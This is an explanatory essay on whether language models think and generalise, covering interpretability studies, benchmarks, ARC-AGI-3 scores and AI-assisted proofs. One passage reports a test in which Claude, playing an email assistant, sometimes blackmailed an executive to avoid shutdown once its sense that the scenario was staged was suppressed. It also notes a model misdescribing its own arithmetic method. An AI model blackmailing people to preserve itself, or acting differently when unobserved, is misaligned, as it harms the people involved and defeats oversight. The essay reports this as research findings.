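Knowledge of the world would reduce the penalty a model receives in training, but this doesn't prove that training produces that knowledge. Much text is easy to predict, and a program that only counts word sequences can learn that "Dumpty" follows "Humpty". Even on the hard sentences, cruder methods reduce the penalty somewhat. For example, a model can reasonably guess "millions" for a mountain measured in pennies without doing any division.

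Agüera y Arcas also defends functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind (or a kidney) is what it does, not what it's made of. A patient with an artificial kidney doesn't care about its materials if it does everything a kidney does. He counts two functions as equivalent when they give indistinguishable outputs for the same inputs. But that has to hold for all inputs, and tests sample only a few. Two methods of addition could agree on every pair of two-digit numbers but give different answers for three-digit ones. The mechanism therefore matters even to a functionalist, because it is evidence about what the outputs would be for untested inputs.

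### Is "statistical approximation" a description of the mechanism?

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered Chen and colleagues in Nature. Their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, argues that people who announce AGI confuse increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself. Marcus published a longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

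Their criticism of benchmarks is persuasive. Like Chollet, they warn that developers can train for a test, and some tests can also be passed by trickery. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. In a medical study they cite, models still answered accurately after the researchers removed key inputs, but their answers became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that can diagnose a patient without the necessary information must be using something else, perhaps a regularity in how people write test questions.

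Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI-driven automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Costs, regulation and slow reorganisation could produce the same figures even if AI systems were very capable.

The reply's argument about mechanism begins with the sound psychological principle that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain people, even photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they reason abstractly. The closest evidence about language models comes from a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news outlets under identical conditions. Their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their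 confidence or withhold judgement, whereas models gave confident verdicts even when the material was flagged as uncertain.

That is a real difference between human and machine judgement, and it matters to anyone who relies on the verdicts. But it is a difference in output. It shows that a finer test can separate people from models where a coarse test couldn't, not what happens inside either. By the same principle as with the pigeons, correct answers can't prove that a model reasons or that it merely approximates. "Statistical approximation" describes what training rewards, and a network could achieve that by storing phrases or by learning to calculate.

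Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. For a language model, we already have the explanation that engineers built it to optimise the prediction of tokens. He would accept a claim of AGI only for behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain. No machine could pass that test once its builders understood it, and a complete neuroscience would disqualify people as well. The explanation is also incomplete. Training for prediction explains why a model tends to be right about 36 + 59 but not how it works out the answer, roughly as natural selection explains why eyes see but not how they work.

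Salvaggio (2026) makes a better objection to the Turing test in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers optimise language models to produce text that resembles human writing, so the resemblance can't serve as independent evidence of a mind behind it. The objection is much weaker when success depends on something other than resemblance. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

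### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal mechanism of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built a substitute network that roughly reproduces the original's activity with 30 million "features". These are patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features affect which others on a given prompt, then suppressed or strengthened those features in the original network to see whether the output changed as the trace predicted.

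For 36 + 59 they found two paths running side by side:

| Path | What the features respond to | What they combine into |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A sum near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | A sum ending in 5 |

The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit path uses a memorised table of single-digit sums, much as people do, but it doesn't carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it still wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

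Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model acquired the two abilities. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process that gave it no description of its method. People also misreport their own thinking. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people confidently gave reasons that had not influenced them. A model may therefore be thinking even when it describes its method incorrectly, but its description is poor evidence of how it thinks.

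The model's two paths give the right answer only when the rough estimate is within five of the true sum. Longer numbers therefore need a finer estimate, more paths or written steps, whereas the column addition taught in schools works unchanged for numbers of any length.

The model also uses the same arithmetic in very different contexts, so the method is not just a memorised answer. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal Polymer. Nobody had asked for a sum, but the model had to supply the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

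### Planning a rhyme

There is evidence that a language model can plan ahead, even though it writes one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and settle on a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

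These features influenced the words in between. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to prepare for "habit" instead and change the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The same intervention at any other position in the couplet they tested had no effect.

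This shows that a next-token predictor can look ahead, though it may often not do so. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some plans. Their tracing gave them satisfying insight in about a quarter of their attempts across all kinds of prompt, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those examples, they write, the tracing captures only a small fraction of what the network does.

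### Unspoken words

People can report some of what their brains process, such as a plan to go shopping, but not the rest, such as the adjustments that keep them upright. Global workspace theory explains this by describing the brain as many specialised processes that work separately, plus a small shared workspace whose contents all of them can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), another Anthropic team, Gurnee and colleagues, asked whether language models have anything that plays the same role as this workspace.

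A transformer processes text in stages called layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers measured how a small change at one layer affects the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ for the token in position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for that token or a later one. The fraction measures how changing the first list affects the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this effect over positions in a thousand varied texts. Multiplying the current activity at layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and converting the result to token scores in the usual way ranks the words that this activity tends to make the model write, now or later. Because of the averaging, the ranking includes words the model could use if the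 occasion arises, not just the word it is about to write.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. In the middle layers, the list contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 came to the top of the list in that order, followed by the answer, 49.

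Many different operations can also use the same pattern. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a wider set of 192 trials, such swaps worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Some abilities don't depend on these patterns. When the researchers swapped the patterns for Spanish and French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that after the team removed the strongest of these patterns throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as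 well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

People show a similar division between practised skills and deliberate reasoning. This division may also explain the model's false account of carrying the 1, if the model does small sums by a practised route that it can't report on. Gurnee and colleagues say that models may handle small whole numbers outside the workspace, but note that their method may fail to detect the relevant patterns.

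The architecture is less like a brain. In global workspace theory, signals travel back and forth between brain regions, and separate processes compete for entry to the workspace. A transformer passes activity forward through its layers once per token. The results of a late layer can reach an early layer only through the token the model writes, which goes back in as input. A model can therefore take only a limited number of steps before it has to write something, whereas a person can think about a problem for an hour without speaking or writing. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors, and they don't know whether anything in the model resembles the sudden burst of activity that, according to the theory, occurs when information enters the workspace.

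These results contradict the idea that language models only match surface patterns. The unspoken "spider" is an intermediate conclusion that later steps use. But the evidence comes mainly from one company's study of its own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the report was still changing as they corresponded with Anthropic, partly because of their questions, so their review was not fully independent. Anthropic has published the code and a demonstration on models with public weights, so outsiders can try to repeat the work.

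### Making a choice and predicting one

Gurnee and colleagues used the same technique to study decisions. They showed a model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat that choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the model's middle layers before it answered, and swapping one word for the other reversed its choice. In a test described by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so, but when researchers suppressed its internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes did, so its choice depended partly on representing the situation as staged.

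A model can therefore represent an option before choosing it and act on that representation. But people supplied the situation and the stakes in both tests, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether models make the same choices as people or make them in the same way. The computer scientist Richard Sutton denies that language models have goals.

The largest attempt to match human choices is Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in Nature in July 2025. They collected 160 psychology experiments, such as gambling games, memory tests and tasks with slot machines whose payouts change, and rewrote them as text. The experiments contain more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. To build Centaur, the team took Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, and trained a small set of additional weights to predict the tokens that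 record what each person chose.

The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back from training, using the same logarithmic penalty as in pre-training. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before this training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for individual tasks. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the choice a person made a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a two-option task. Llama was already a capable language model before it was trained on human choices, but it predicted them no better than the psychologists' much simpler models.

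Critics accept that Centaur predicts people's choices well but dispute what this shows about whether it thinks as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a short-term memory test, and it recalled as many as 256 digits, whereas people recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". A participant who understood this would have answered "J", but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues let Centaur complete experiments by itself and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

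A model can predict a person's choices well and still behave unlike a person when it makes its own. Suppose someone plays two slot machines and stays with the same machine on 80% of turns. The rule "same as last time" predicts her choices with 80% accuracy, although it ignores payouts. It is this accurate because it is given her real previous choice each time, including the switches it predicted wrongly. If the rule played by itself, it would stay with its first machine forever. Centaur is much more sophisticated, but its headline scores also come from predicting each choice given the person's real history.

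A model that chose as people do would respond to the same causes. If a larger prize makes people take more risks, it should make the model take more risks too, and a longer list of digits should overload the model as it does people. Centaur's predictions pass some tests of this kind, such as the changed stories, and fail others, such as the digits. Psychologists may find Centaur very useful for forecasting an experiment's results before they pay participants. The failures matter less for AGI, since most definitions don't require a machine to share human limits.

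### Cause and effect

Good decisions depend on knowing what an action would change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels, and some critics argue that language models can't get past the lowest. Suppose doctors treat 200 patients, half with a severe illness and half with a mild one, and mostly give a drug to the severe cases:

| Illness | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
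|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| **All** | **58 of 100 (58%)** | **72 of 100 (72%)** |

Association is about what tends to go with what. Patients who took the drug recovered less often, 58% against 72%. Intervention is about what would happen if somebody acted, for instance by giving the drug to everyone. If severity is the only thing that affected who received it, we can average the two groups equally:

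$$P(\text{recover} \mid do(\text{drug})) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$$

The notation $do$ marks an action rather than an observation. The same sum for giving nobody the drug is 0.60, so the drug helps, although the association suggested that it does harm.

Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case. Maria was severely ill, took the drug and recovered. Even a perfect trial can't show whether she would have recovered without it. If the drug never prevents a recovery, it caused the recovery of 20% of patients like Maria, because 40 of every 50 who recovered on the drug would have recovered without it. If it helps some patients and harms others, the figure could be as high as 100%, and the table would be the same. Determining whether the drug caused Maria's recovery requires knowledge of how it works in the body.

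Pearl and others proved that data from one level generally can't answer questions at a higher level. Because pre-training fits the statistics of text, the critics conclude that a language model is confined to association. In a 2023 paper, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts that people have written down.

But the theorem limits what can follow from observations of patients, and text contains much more than that. It includes the results of trials, instructions for repairing a boiler, and arguments about whether a war could have been avoided. A model that reads "we gave the drug to a random half of the patients, and 70% of them recovered" has received information about an intervention. Pearl himself acknowledged in a 2023 interview that language models can get around the barrier in this way. (Yann LeCun's doubt that text can teach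 the workings of the physical world is a separate objection.)

Reading the results of other people's experiments is different from working out a new result. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested whether 17 language models could tell if a causal claim follows from a set of stated correlations, and most did little better than chance. The models predated reasoning models, so the result is a poor guide to current systems, but it shows that a model can have plenty of causal knowledge and still be bad at causal inference. The same year, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a network can learn a strategy for experimenting purely by imitating an expert's experiments. It could then use the strategy to discover new causal relationships, provided it could act for itself when tested.

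Agents can act and observe the results. When one deletes a line of code and reruns the tests, it sees the effect of its own change, and reinforcement learning on such tasks rewards changes that work. An agent can also test many counterfactuals in software by restoring a program to its earlier state and rerunning the same failure with one thing changed. Chen and colleagues treat the ability to answer counterfactual questions as all that having a world model requires. A patient like Maria can't be restored to her earlier state, so an agent, like a doctor, has to rely on what it knows about how the drug works.

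## Can language models solve problems unlike any they have seen?

Language models have learned so much that it's hard to tell how well they would handle a problem their knowledge didn't cover. Similarly, if an exam reuses last year's questions, a student who memorised the answers can get the same mark as one who understands the subject, and new questions are needed to tell them apart. Chollet's definition of intelligence stresses learning unfamiliar skills, so testing for it requires problems that no model has seen.

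Some problems are newer than others. A familiar kind of sum with different numbers is barely new, and a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule is newer. An open question in mathematics is new in the sense that nobody knows the answer, although textbooks may contain every method needed to find it.

### How benchmarks leak into training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train on much of the public web, where people post benchmarks and discuss the answers. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions have leaked, and a model can solve half of such questions without having seen the answers. It might recall the 40 leaked answers and solve 30 of the other 60, scoring 70% instead of 50%.

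Testing models on new questions of the same kind can show whether contamination has inflated their scores. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote about a thousand school arithmetic problems in the style of a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the benchmark, while the best models of the time scored almost the same on both. Contamination had raised some scores, but it accounted for only a small part of them.

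Keeping questions private stops models from memorising them, but a developer can still generate millions of similar ones and train on those. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, believes something like this happened to the first two versions, deliberately or not. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a puzzle as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the test's name nor its colour code. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses.

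A system can also do well on such a test without being general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with only 75 million weights, which the company trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. The model can't hold a conversation or add up a bill, but Cognizant reports that it solved about 76% of a public set of first-generation tasks, with two attempts at each. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip.

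### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models and ordinary language models on four puzzles. To try to avoid contamination, they chose puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023.

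The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Both failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle, but went wrong after a few moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The Apple team suspected larger river-crossing puzzles were rare in the training text. They concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

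Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude Opus listed as co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving them. Writing out every move for a tall Tower of Hanoi could also exceed the maximum length of a model's answer. When he asked for a short program to print the moves instead, the models wrote one. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but the point about impossible puzzles held up. Marcus sided with Apple, arguing that conventional software had solved the Tower of Hanoi since the 1950s and a machine close to AGI should manage it too.

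A Spanish team, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, then repeated some of the tests with the flaws removed. When given solvable river-crossing puzzles, models could solve them with more than 100 pairs of travellers. They still had trouble with towers of about eight discs, even when the researchers split the work into stages, so the length limit couldn't fully explain the failures.

This remaining failure has little to do with novelty, since the Tower of Hanoi is among the best-known puzzles in computer science. Solving it with eight discs takes 255 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has about an 8% chance ($0.99^{255}$) of finishing without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is about 77%. The dispute was mostly about carrying out a long procedure without mistakes, and the models involved are now well over a year old.

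### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Each task in the ARC-AGI tests is meant to be new to the test-taker and to require almost no knowledge beyond what the designers call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. In the first two generations, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to drop every shape to the bottom, or to delete everything except the largest shape.

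| Generation | Task | Typical time for a person | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 30 seconds | About 20% for the 2020 competition winner; 53.5% in the 2024 competition |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same format, with more steps and interacting rules | 5 minutes | 24% for the 2025 competition winner |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Discover the rules and goal of a game by playing it | 8 minutes | 0.37% for the best model at launch; 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness |

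The competitions limit computing power, so commercial models could score much higher. OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Making models larger had barely raised scores in the previous five years, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest models of March 2026 still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning steps. This is good evidence that reasoning gives models an ability to handle new problems that they don't get from pre-training alone, even if practice on similar puzzles inflated the later scores.

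ARC-AGI-3 replaced single puzzles with small turn-based games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Players aren't told the controls, the rules or the aim, and have to work them out from how the cells change. In the public game ls20, the player moves a block through a maze. Crossing certain tiles changes a small pattern, and the level ends when the player reaches a marked spot with the matching pattern. Moves use up a limited supply of energy, and the player has three lives. Random play wins the easy first level about once in 355 attempts, but later levels combine several mechanics and need a plan.

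Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game the first time they saw it, not that everyone can solve every game.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes. For each completed level it is:

$$S = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

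Here $a$ is the number of actions the system took, and $h$ is the number taken by the second-best human tester. Suppose that person needed 20 actions and the system needed 40. The ratio $h/a$ is 0.5, and squaring it gives a score of 25% for the level. With 25 actions the system would get 64%, and with 20 or fewer it would get 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a score of 25% on the last level would add about 8 percentage points to the game's score.

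Another passage of the paper gives the baseline as an "upper-median" human result, which is easier to match, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) uses that version. Both versions count only actions in the game, so reasoning for longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

A system could therefore score 63% by solving every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest. An average person wouldn't score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

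### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Language models started close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026 the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra, the model with which OpenAI announced the AGI era, scored 62.7%. It also scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published both figures on the day of the launch, from the same partly private set of games but with two different harnesses. The costs, to the nearest thousand dollars, are what ARC Prize paid to run the test:

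| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper with the Standard harness because Astra then finished the games in fewer moves.

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps any notes it writes but loses its private reasoning from earlier moves. OpenAI had complained about this in July, and had also objected that the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of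 cutting off its beginning.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was on the screen. This is close to what the test was meant to detect, since a system that pressed buttons until something happened would use far too many moves.

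There is a good case for treating 62.7% as Astra's real score. Every model gets the same minimal interface, so differences in score reflect differences between models. ARC Prize had also learned to distrust elaborate harnesses. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, presumably because its human designers had built in a strategy that suited the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. TNW also criticises the many reports, including its own, that compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

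The argument for accepting the 99.9% score is that the adapter contains no advice about the games. Its features are documented settings that any developer can turn on when using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI uses them in its own products, although Live Science calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rivals. The same settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth of the previous amount. A person who forgot every thought between moves except what they had written down would also play badly, and their score would be a poor measure of how well they learn.

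The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether a language model can learn an unfamiliar game, because it describes the system people can actually use and the help that system gets is general. Only Astra's 62.7% score is comparable with the scores of models that ran on the Standard harness. The gap between the two scores indicates that Astra's own notes left out a lot of what it had worked out.

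One result doesn't fully fit OpenAI's explanation. TNW points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. At that setting Astra has little private reasoning to preserve, so some of the gain probably comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

Critics also noticed that OpenAI's draft announcement gave a score of 98.6%, while the published one gave 99.9%. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's table, at different effort levels, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of several results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under varied conditions until the score improves. Here it raised the score by 1.3 points, which makes no important difference.

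ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this about Astra. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The real world is more complicated, and often nobody can say when a task is finished. Keeping the test set private also doesn't rule out that a developer trained a model on many similar games. In September ARC Prize was still considering what the next test should measure, and named open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves as candidates.

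### Unsolved mathematics

Research mathematics offers something like a test of innovation. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains problems that mathematicians wrote to be difficult even for specialists, with answers that a program can check. The best model solved about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for September 2026, or 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version. The correction, in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, so contamination is harder to rule out than it would be for an independent test.

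The people who write such problems know the answers. A problem that nobody has solved avoids this weakness, but it can be hard to tell whether a problem is unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which Epoch AI has also drawn on for a test set. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful but showed an ability to search rather than to solve new problems.

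The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt later made a stronger claim, that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry than usual. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that his paper marked every paragraph as written by a person or by an AI and linked to the conversations. This made his claim easier to audit than most later announcements.

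In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems, according to figures from The Guardian cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Mathematicians think the proof looks correct, but according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, they had not fully vetted it by late November.

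Even a correct proof would not show that the model's idea was new. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. He says that OpenAI reached its result by the same route. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports accusations that OpenAI used unpublished research which mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, and that OpenAI strongly denies any wrongdoing. If the accusations were true, the central idea would have come from people, and the result would be much weaker evidence that the model could find such an idea itself. Keeping test problems private cannot prevent this kind of contamination. In October OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts, many of them with proofs that a computer can check, but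 confirming them all will take time.

A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked far more thoroughly. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on a single line. If he was right, there is a strict limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For primes up to a trillion, for example, the estimate is about 37.6 billion, which is off by only 38,262. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms.

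A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis was correct and that the code compiled without errors. Two independent tools then established that Alpöge had proved that exact statement, not an easier one with the same name. Finally, several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, so a bug in any one of them is unlikely to have let a mistake through.

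The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). Under its rules, it considers a prize only after a proof has been published, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the proof. People have yet to understand the argument, since a written version runs to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered all the mathematics around it. Still, the checks leave very little doubt that the theorem is true.

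They don't show who had the ideas. The evidence for that is Alpöge's own account, which Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) summarises. He says he steered the work towards the right setting, and that Claude then supplied the step he expects to astonish mathematicians, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had begun trading on the stock market the day before, though he says the timing of the proof was a coincidence. A record of the conversations, like the one Schmitt published, would settle much of this.

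If his account is accurate, a language model has contributed a new idea to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, and recall can't explain that. In March the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach, which now looks doubtful for mathematics. But the same paper gave two conditions for reasoning models to succeed, and mathematics meets both: the model must know the field well, and there must be an exact way to check its answers. The proof shows that a model can go beyond what people know in such a field. It is much weaker evidence that a model can do so in a field with little written knowledge or no reliable way to check answers.

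Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, draws the broader conclusion that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps models from surpassing people in every field (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He argues that the remaining gaps are specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He reasons that AI research, for example, is less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models must be intelligent enough to automate it. This inference is risky because language models' abilities don't track difficulty the way people's do. A person who can do very hard things can usually learn easier ones. Astra all but completed both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, yet it did worse than its predecessor at customer support for a bank when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own benchmarks.

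## Why do language models not learn from experience as people do?

A bank that hires a customer support worker expects her to make mistakes in the first week and far fewer after six months. By then she has learned which complaints are urgent, which forms confuse people and what her manager means by "soon". A language model in the same job would begin its thousandth conversation with the same weights as its first. It could improve if somebody wrote better instructions or trained a new version, but doing the work would not by itself make it better.

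The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes running into this problem after more than a hundred hours of building small tools with language models. He wanted the models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. A beginner might have done no better at first, but his human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He couldn't give a model lasting feedback of that kind, so he kept hiring people. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly compared an agent to an employee or intern and said that agents could not yet do such a person's work (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison).

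Both men were judging models that are now more than a year old. Models have improved greatly since then, but mostly because developers trained better ones.

### What a model can learn within its context window

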